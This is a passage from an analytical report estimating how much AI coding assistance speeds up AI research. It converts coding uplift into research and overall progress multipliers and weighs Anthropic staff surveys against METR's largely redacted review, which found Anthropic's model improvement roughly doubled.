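| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. With autocomplete alone, commits had risen by about 36% and releases by 10%. More new apps also appeared in most of the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four.

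Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a chain of CES functions, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much while the later effort stays fixed, output at the later stage rises by a factor of:

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ is the same kind of substitution parameter as in Davidson's model, calculated from the elasticity of substitution, σ. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If θ is 0.9, unlimited code slightly more than doubles it. The formula does not include the further gains people can make by moving time from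 writing code to reviewing it.

The estimate is closer to the strict bottlenecks in AI Futures Project's December 2025 model than to Davidson's looser ones. It doesn't directly test either assumption, because Demirer and colleagues estimated substitution between successive stages of software production, while the forecasting models depend on substitution between different tasks in AI research.

Other workplace records show a bottleneck in code review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI at different times, using 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings from 718 firms. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, included more comments and led to more revisions. At the company He and colleagues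 studied, human reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests, and automated review took over much of the work. A firm can therefore relieve the bottleneck by accepting less human checking.

A laboratory may lose less of its coding gain than these numbers suggest, because researchers can use a script for an experiment without releasing it to customers. The laboratory still needs people to check the code and interpret the results, and a hidden bug can make a bad idea look good. The 30% increase in releases can't be used as an estimate of the research speedup, because a count of products doesn't measure how much anyone learned. The study also covers developers with very different jobs and leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

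### Comparing one AI model with another

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which METR published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, so this is the kind of engineering that AI laboratories do.

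People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speedup of 1.8. The task was fixed, so participants could not hold back the work that suits AI best.

The pilot compared two models, so it didn't measure the speedup from either one over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they were without AI, Fable 5 would have made them about 2.7 times as fast. METR also counted only the hours people spent actively working, so the speedup measures how much human labour the newer model saved. The calendar time could have changed by a different amount.

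Success on a fixed task may not carry over to ordinary work either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports that better benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work, and argues that assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their jobs. In the pilot, METR had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, whereas researchers at a laboratory have to choose both themselves. A model that halves the time they spend on a script may help much less with those choices.

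## How much of a coding gain becomes faster AI progress?

Trials of coding tools measure how much AI speeds up coding, but forecasts depend on how much it speeds up research, which is usually much less. In an illustrative example, doubling coding speed makes software research about 12% faster and overall AI progress only about 6% faster.

### From coding speed to overall progress

The first conversion, from coding uplift to research labour uplift, uses Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time and coding takes a share *s* of it. If AI makes coding *u* times as fast, coding now takes *s*/*u*, while the other work still takes 1 − *s*. The research labour uplift is the old time divided by the new time:

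$$\text{research labour uplift}=\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/u}$$

The other work takes as long as before no matter how large *u* becomes, so the uplift can't exceed 1/(1 − *s*). If coding is 40% of the work, even instant coding would make the staff only 1.67 times as productive.

Suppose the coding uplift is 2. A project that used to take 100 hours, 40 of them coding, now takes 60 hours of other work and 20 of coding, so the research labour uplift is 100/80, or 1.25.

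Research speeds up by less than the labour uplift because the laboratory still has the same compute for experiments. A simple way to account for this is to raise the labour uplift to a power below 1, called the labour exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the labour doubles the pace of software research. The last step is to average the faster software progress with the unchanged growth in computing power to estimate overall AI progress.

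| Quantity | Illustrative assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | AI doubles coding speed | 2 |
| Research labour uplift | Coding is 40% of research time | 1.25 |
| Research speedup | Labour exponent of 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Overall progress multiplier | Software is half of all progress | 1.06 |

Skipping the middle steps causes a large error. The imaginary laboratory from earlier sections reaches its threshold in 60 months without AI. Entering the coding uplift of 2 as a constant research speedup shortens the wait to 40 months, while the converted value of 1.12 shortens it only to about 57.

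### Which step changes the answer most?

The first conversion cuts the gain from 100% to 25%, and each later step roughly halves what is left. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Overall progress multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 1.06 |
| Software is all of AI progress | 1.12 |
| Labour exponent of 1, so compute is no bottleneck | 1.13 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 1.15 |
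| AI doubles the speed of all research work | 1.21 |

Modest help with every research task speeds up AI progress more than unlimited help with coding alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two kinds of improvement. In its model, better technology gets more research out of each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another, the share that only people can do limits the gains from using computing power more efficiently.

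The share of progress due to software matters least. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress that include threefold and tenfold a year, while training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year. From those figures, software's share is between about 40% and 60%, a range that would change the example's result only from 1.05 to 1.07.

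The labour exponent matters much more when the labour uplift is large. At a labour uplift of 1.25, an exponent of 0.3 gives a research speedup of 1.07 and an exponent of 0.7 gives 1.17. At a labour uplift of 4, the same exponents give 1.5 and 2.6.

### How much of research does faster coding reach?

AI is best at software tasks whose results it can easily check, because it can write tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research says that these tasks include building internal tools, writing fast versions of precisely specified experiments, and some work on prompts. Most research at AI companies either needs expensive experiments to check it or takes judgement to design and interpret. Greenblatt therefore expects extremely strong performance on easily checked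 tasks alone to speed up a company's research moderately before something else limits it.

Amdahl's law may understate the gain, however, because it assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. When code takes less time to write, they can run a more elaborate experiment or test an idea they would have skipped. The gain is larger if code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, as in the square-root rule used earlier for the imaginary laboratory. With coding at 40% of the work, that kind of rule gives a labour uplift of 1.32 instead of 1.25 for a coding uplift of 2, and 2.5 instead of 1.56 for a coding uplift of 10.

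Kwa used Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in merged code to test how strict the limit is. If coding was half the work and people needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could never use more than twice as much code, however fast they wrote it. An eightfold rise would exceed that limit, unless people were writing a lot of code they didn't need.

Kwa then calculated the labour uplift for different degrees of substitution and found that it stayed near 2.8, even though the implied coding uplift varied widely. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people should spend less time coding, so producing eight times the code would take a coding uplift of 23 or more. If it is a good substitute, they should spend nearly all their time coding, and a coding uplift of about 4 is enough.

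The result assumes that people allocate their time well and that a line of code is as valuable as before. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per completed change. Kwa corrected for these extra lines, using a central value of about 1.8, and for AI helping less with high-stakes code, and got a labour uplift between 1.8 and 2.1. His overall estimate for Anthropic, counting only coding agents, was about 2.5. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

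"Cadillac tasks" let AI contribute more than the old division of hours would allow, but some may add little value. Kwa, of METR, gives the example of redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. In METR's May survey, the median self-reported gain in speed was threefold, well above the gain in value. A forecaster should start from the gain in value, because extra code brings a threshold closer only if it improves the research.

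### Can more labour make up for a shortage of chips?

The labour exponent reflects how well research labour can replace experiment compute, which is disputed. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can overcome a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and chips eventually limit progress. A constant labour exponent corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1.

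In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Write *K* for research compute, *H* for staff, *w* for wages and *r* for the price of compute. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, then:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

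The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second version measures compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose relative to the cost of a researcher, even though each computation became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

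The first version is closer to the truth if small experiments are good guides to large models, and the second is closer if experiments have to get larger as frontier models do.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio would distort both. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. The finding of strong substitution also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line.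 Whitfill and Wu also co-authored the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's findings inconclusive.

The next table shows how much the answer changes the research speedup for three labour uplifts, with compute fixed and labour and compute weighted equally. The value 0.87 corresponds to the substitution parameter in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour uplift 1.25 | Labour uplift 4 | Labour uplift 100 |
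|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.12 | 2.3 | 35 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unless the elasticity is zero, its value hardly affects the speedup while AI's help is modest, but it matters a great deal once AI multiplies labour a hundredfold. The econometric dispute over the elasticity therefore matters more for how fast AI improves after it automates coding than for when it automates coding, unless the elasticity is very low.

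In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland give one argument against a very low value. They imagine a company with as much compute as a real AI laboratory but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a laboratory with a large staff of fast automated researchers to make much more. That doesn't necessarily follow. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, making researchers ten times slower would cut the pace of research to about an eighth, while making them ten times faster would raise it by only 26%.

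Researchers can also respond to a shortage of chips by changing what they work on. AI Futures Project expects that companies with abundant AI labour would favour projects that need more thought and less compute. Its December model leaves this out, and Lifland cited the omission as a reason to expect somewhat faster progress after the Automated Coder than the model predicts. Before then, the effect is probably smaller, because labour is not yet abundant enough to justify giving up projects that need many chips. Switching projects would also help little if the important discoveries only show up in large training runs.

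### Getting more from each experiment

The AI Futures Model applies research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, after accounting for the shortage of compute, so better taste can raise output even when every chip is busy. In the illustrative chain, a 50% improvement in taste would raise the research speedup from 1.12 to 1.68 and the overall progress multiplier from 1.06 to 1.34, a larger effect than making coding instant.

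For this reason, the model treats taste as a separate skill that AI must acquire after it can do all the coding. The time from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how much coding has already sped up research, how good AI's taste is by then, and how quickly that taste improves. Once research is fully automated, taste could drive a feedback loop by itself, with better taste leading to better software and better software leading to AI with better taste. Progress accelerates without more chips if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

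There is little evidence on how much research could gain from better taste. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Greenblatt guessed that the median employee of an AI company uses compute a tenth as effectively as the best. Extrapolating beyond the best human, he thought much better taste and perfect implementation could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. The informal survey behind AI 2027 had put the gap between median and best researchers at only 3.25 times. Since both models of superhuman research extrapolate from this gap, a threefold disagreement about its size produces a much larger disagreement about later speedups.

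Current systems have less research taste than their coding suggests. Greenblatt gave AI agents the research task of improving something already well optimised. They made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, mostly by adjusting details. Their main weaknesses were finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thinks AI's research taste is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks, and is at least several years from matching that of the best human researchers.

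But weak taste doesn't rule out a large speedup. As Greenblatt understands it, much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal research, so fast engineers with mediocre taste could still contribute a lot if people supplied the ideas.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the labour uplift

Greenblatt measures the research labour uplift as "serial labor acceleration", which is how much faster a company's staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. Speeding up staff helps more than increasing their number by the same factor. This partly explains why Greenblatt uses a labour exponent of 0.55, while Kwa's February model, which counts added labour, has one of about 0.21.

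His estimates for research engineering rose quickly. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he put the October 2025 speedup somewhat below 1.3. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives about 1.4 for the start of 2026 and 1.6 for OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. After Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April, he raised the figure to about 1.75 and put the uplift across all research labour at about 1.55.

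Those last figures come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which responds to a staff survey Anthropic published. Greenblatt thought a 4x uplift was very unlikely and believed that well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5x. He called his own estimate a low-confidence guess.

To convert labour uplift into progress, he raises it to the power 0.55 and assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress:

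$$\text{overall progress multiplier}=\tfrac{2}{3}\,(\text{labour uplift})^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

An uplift of 4 would make research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. His own estimate of 1.55 implies that research would be about 1.27 times as fast and overall progress 1.18 times as fast. With Kwa's July estimate of 2.5, research would be 1.65 times as fast and overall progress 1.44 times as fast. The two estimates are three months apart, so some of the difference may reflect better models, but they also rest on different evidence.

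Greenblatt's formula implies that doubling overall progress would take a labour uplift of about 5.3. He considered exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the required uplift falls from 21 to 3.7 over that range. As he understood it, AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. A company could therefore know its exact labour uplift without knowing how close it was to doubling its progress.

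A high measured uplift would also change Greenblatt's forecast in a way the formula leaves out. He wrote that if he came to believe the uplift was 4, his median wait for the Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3. Most of that change would come from learning that current AI was closer to the milestone than he had thought, and a smaller part from expecting faster progress. Uplift is both a cause of progress and evidence of how far AI has come, so a forecaster who uses it for both purposes has to separate the two effects.

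### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

The conversion chain gives the speedup at one moment and leaves out the feedback from faster research to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this loop is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". It requires:

$$\begin{aligned}&(\text{return to research})\\&\times(\text{gain in research effort from better AI})\\&\times(\text{gain in AI capability from better algorithms})>1\end{aligned}$$

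Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product of the factors is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one.

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

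Cunningham and colleagues then used the Anthropic survey that Greenblatt had questioned to estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If AI had made staff four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain would be about 9% per point. They considered this estimate too high. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be strengthening.

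The fourfold figure describes labour, while the threshold applies to total research effort, which also includes experiment compute. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold labour uplift raises research effort 2.15-fold, or about 5% per point, which puts the loop further below the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the paper's highest estimate, while research effort still triples, the required gain per point falls from 15% to about 7%. But research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would imply a lower return to research, which would raise the threshold again.

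The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with parts of model training where it can check results easily. Some of these parts have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Fast early algorithmic gains may therefore be a poor guide to later ones. AI might also become much better at research tasks with clear scores while improving more slowly at the broader work that defines transformative AI.

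A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still bring a forecast forward by years, because growth in staff and computing power keeps adding new improvements for the loop to enlarge. At 9% a point, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, so each improvement in software eventually leads to another 60% as large, then 36%, and so on. If the strength stays constant, the total comes to 2.5 times the original improvement, or about 1.5 times at 5% a point.

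## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. This is the closest measurement to what forecasters have had to guess, but its plausible range is wide, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's staff have reported far larger gains in their own productivity, while records of research tasks at OpenAI suggest that AI agents are improving slowly.

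### What Anthropic's staff reported

For the system card, or technical document, released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic asked seven of its researchers how much an early version of the model had helped them. One reported being about twice as productive, five reported gains of 15% to 40%, and one gave no number. The median of the six numbers is a gain of 25%, or an uplift of 1.25.

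Later figures are much higher. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff's estimates of their uplift from Claude Mythos Preview had a geometric mean of 4. The company wrote that it took this result seriously and that the result matched its own experience. By October, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model put their uplift at about 12 in informal Slack polls. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

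| Model | Reported uplift | Type of figure | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.25 | Median | Six researchers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 | Geometric mean | Staff |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 | Average in informal polls | Staff who chose to reply |
| Strongest internal model, October 2026 | About 12 | Average in informal polls | Users of that model who chose to reply |

These figures don't show that AI became ten times as helpful in a year, partly because they are different kinds of average. The six answers about Sonnet 4.5 have a median of 1.25, a geometric mean of 1.35 and an ordinary mean of 1.38. The choice of average matters more when answers are more spread out. Another of Anthropic's system cards gave a median of 2 and a mean above 3 for the same group of power users, according to wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong. It is also unclear whether the 12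 is an average, since The Indian Express reports it as one and other outlets report it as the highest estimate.

People who use the strongest model and choose to answer a Slack poll about it probably gain more from it than their colleagues do. Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. Redwood Research suggests that the simplest reading of the 4 is a research labour uplift, meaning that AI is as useful as having the technical staff work four times as fast. Some respondents might instead have estimated how much time AI saved on that week's tasks, which usually gives a higher figure.

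Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development (R&D). METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

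METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Staff can correctly answer in a survey that a model can't replace a researcher, even if it already makes researchers much faster.

### How much research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on how well Claude judges its own role.

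Benjamin Todd, who founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the index. He concluded that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes him. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

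The index can't be converted directly into a speedup. If people spent no time on the 26% of work that Claude leads and moved to the remaining work, the rule used in Kwa's model would give a research labour uplift of 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35. If supervising Claude took them half as long as doing that work themselves, the uplift would be only 1.15. But both figures leave out any help with the other 74%, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The true uplift could therefore be well above 1.35.

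### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR avoided many of these problems by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then asking why. It worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

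The team interviewed about 15 key staff and saw records that outsiders almost never see. As thezvi lists them, they included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past improvements in algorithms, in the use of chips and in the use of data
- training compute in each area of research
- headcount, and which staff contributed to which advances
- lines of code, pull requests and spending on AI agents
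- internal surveys of uplift by team, and documents on research that AI did autonomously

METR thinks the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely know more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR thought a clear acceleration of Anthropic's overall progress would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power. Its report explains that a company would probably need a remarkable increase in its other inputs to overcome both (cited here from uncutnews' German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Most of the METR staff on the project still came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, although they disagreed among themselves and were very uncertain.

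### Comparing two slopes

The public version of METR's report centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and compared the slope after October 2025 with the slope before it:

$$\text{acceleration}=\frac{\text{AECI points gained per year after October 2025}}{\text{AECI points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

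The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post about METR's chart, uses a recent trend of 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

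The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one version of the analysis. METR also tried other reasonable versions, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic's progress has hardly accelerated.

The measured acceleration depends heavily on which models are included. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and Model 4 in September or October. In thezvi's view, these internal models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed, which the public models alone would leave open.

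A single jump in scores can be mistaken for an acceleration. Suppose a company's scores rise by 15 points a year, and halfway through one year it releases a larger type of model that adds 7 points at once. If it releases models evenly throughout the year, a straight line fitted to that year's scores rises by about 25 points. Progress appears to have sped up by a factor of 1.7, although the pace was 15 points a year both before and after the jump. A forecaster who projected the steeper line into the next year would overestimate the score at the end of that year by about 10 points.

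To test how much this might matter, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start speeding up research raised that figure to 1.69, so most of the acceleration remained even with a jump. dprkay concluded that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. All of these lines rest on few recent points, which may not all be independent. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date with a public model, so dprkay suspects that each is a version of the same underlying model as the public one.

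When METR included models from all developers, it estimated an acceleration of only 1.4, and it gave two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the earlier slope too shallow or the later one too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case the estimate that includes all developers could be the misleading one.

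A company that starts behind its rivals can also speed up by catching up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, part of the increase will disappear now that Anthropic has reached the frontier. METR likewise lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

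AECI also covers only tasks whose results are easy to check. AI can practise such tasks during training, so its scores might rise faster than its ability to do vaguer work. METR therefore limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". But METR also saw evidence that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

METR estimated from the slopes and its other evidence that the current pace is about twice the historical rate. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

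### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Growth in inputs that was already under way before October 2025 is part of the old slope, so an input has to start growing faster to make the slope steeper. METR examined the growth of Anthropic's training compute and was confident that it had not sped up enough to explain the change.

METR's statement rules out the simplest alternative to AI as an explanation, faster growth in training compute, but a company can also hire more people, buy better data or run more experiments. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much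 of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of it came from AI.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. The 80% therefore applies to the current pace of about 2, not the slope of 1.9, which averages over the whole year.

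For the imaginary laboratory from earlier sections, these numbers imply a research speedup of 2.6. Its effective compute used to double four times a year, with two doublings from computing power and two from software. If its progress is now twice as fast, it gets eight doublings a year, four more than before. AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 3.2 doublings, so AI has raised the pace from 4 doublings to 7.2, or 1.8 times the old pace. Computing power still contributes two of those 7.2 doublings, so software has to contribute the other 5.2, which is 2.6 times as many as before.

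The next table repeats the calculation for other values in METR's report. It keeps AI's share at 80%, although the share might well be different if the total acceleration were smaller.

| Total acceleration | Pace due to AI, compared with the old pace | Research speedup, if software was half of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, METR's low case | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 1.4, with all developers' models | 1.32 | 1.6 |
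| 2, METR's central judgement | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 3, METR's high case | 2.6 | 4.2 |

The required speedup also depends on software's share of earlier progress. METR's central judgement implies a research speedup of 2.3 if that share was 60%, and 3 if it was 40%.

These figures compare the company with its own past, while the research speedup defined earlier compares it with a copy of today's company that has no AI. That copy would also benefit from any new staff or better data. If the remaining 0.8 doublings come from such improvements in software research, software would double 2.8 times a year without AI and doubles six times with it. The research speedup is then about 2.1, and overall progress is eight doublings a year instead of 4.8, or about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to what Lifland and colleagues inferred. A reasonable central range for the research speedup is therefore 2.1 to 2.6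 when software is half of progress, though the total acceleration is uncertain by much more than this difference.

The calculation leaves out some help that AI was already giving at the old pace. Correcting for this would raise the estimates somewhat, but people's estimates of AI's effect on research before late 2025 were small.

The staff polls look less extreme once labour uplift is converted into research speedup. With the labour exponent of 0.5 from the previous section, even a true research labour uplift of 12 would speed up software research only 3.5-fold and overall progress 2.2-fold. METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling, but treated the polls as very weak evidence. A research speedup of 2.6 would require a labour uplift of nearly 7, far above Greenblatt's April estimate of 1.55. Either AI's help grew very quickly over the summer, or labour matters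 more than that exponent implies, or METR's central estimate is too high.

The acceleration came from partial automation, not from AI replacing researchers. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact parts of model training on their own, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Partial automation is the stage about which forecasters have had the least evidence.

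METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information. The finding is also weaker support for a speedup that keeps rising than evidence of further acceleration would be, because diminishing returns could gradually reduce the effect of AI's help even if no input ran out.

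### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as well as the detailed description of the data, and METR's findings did depend on the redacted material. According to thezvi, Anthropic also removed the analysis of various bottlenecks.

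The 80% estimate is a judgement that outsiders largely have to take on trust. They can redraw the trend lines on the AECI chart, as dprkay did, but they can't check how quickly Anthropic's algorithms improved, which would be the most direct evidence of faster software progress. They also can't check the training compute records behind METR's confidence that compute growth didn't cause the acceleration, or judge whether hiring or the redacted factor contributed more to the acceleration than AI did.

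Publishing the redacted evidence would not settle the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended them at more length in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster and that the information was commercially sensitive. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI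 was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much".

He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it has commercial reasons to appear fast and to keep its methods secret. Its analysis would therefore be most useful if it included data that outsiders could examine, especially the algorithmic efficiency figures.

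### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

One warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. In its August 2026 public risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2.

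METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No published method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, given that the confidence interval for METR's AECI estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

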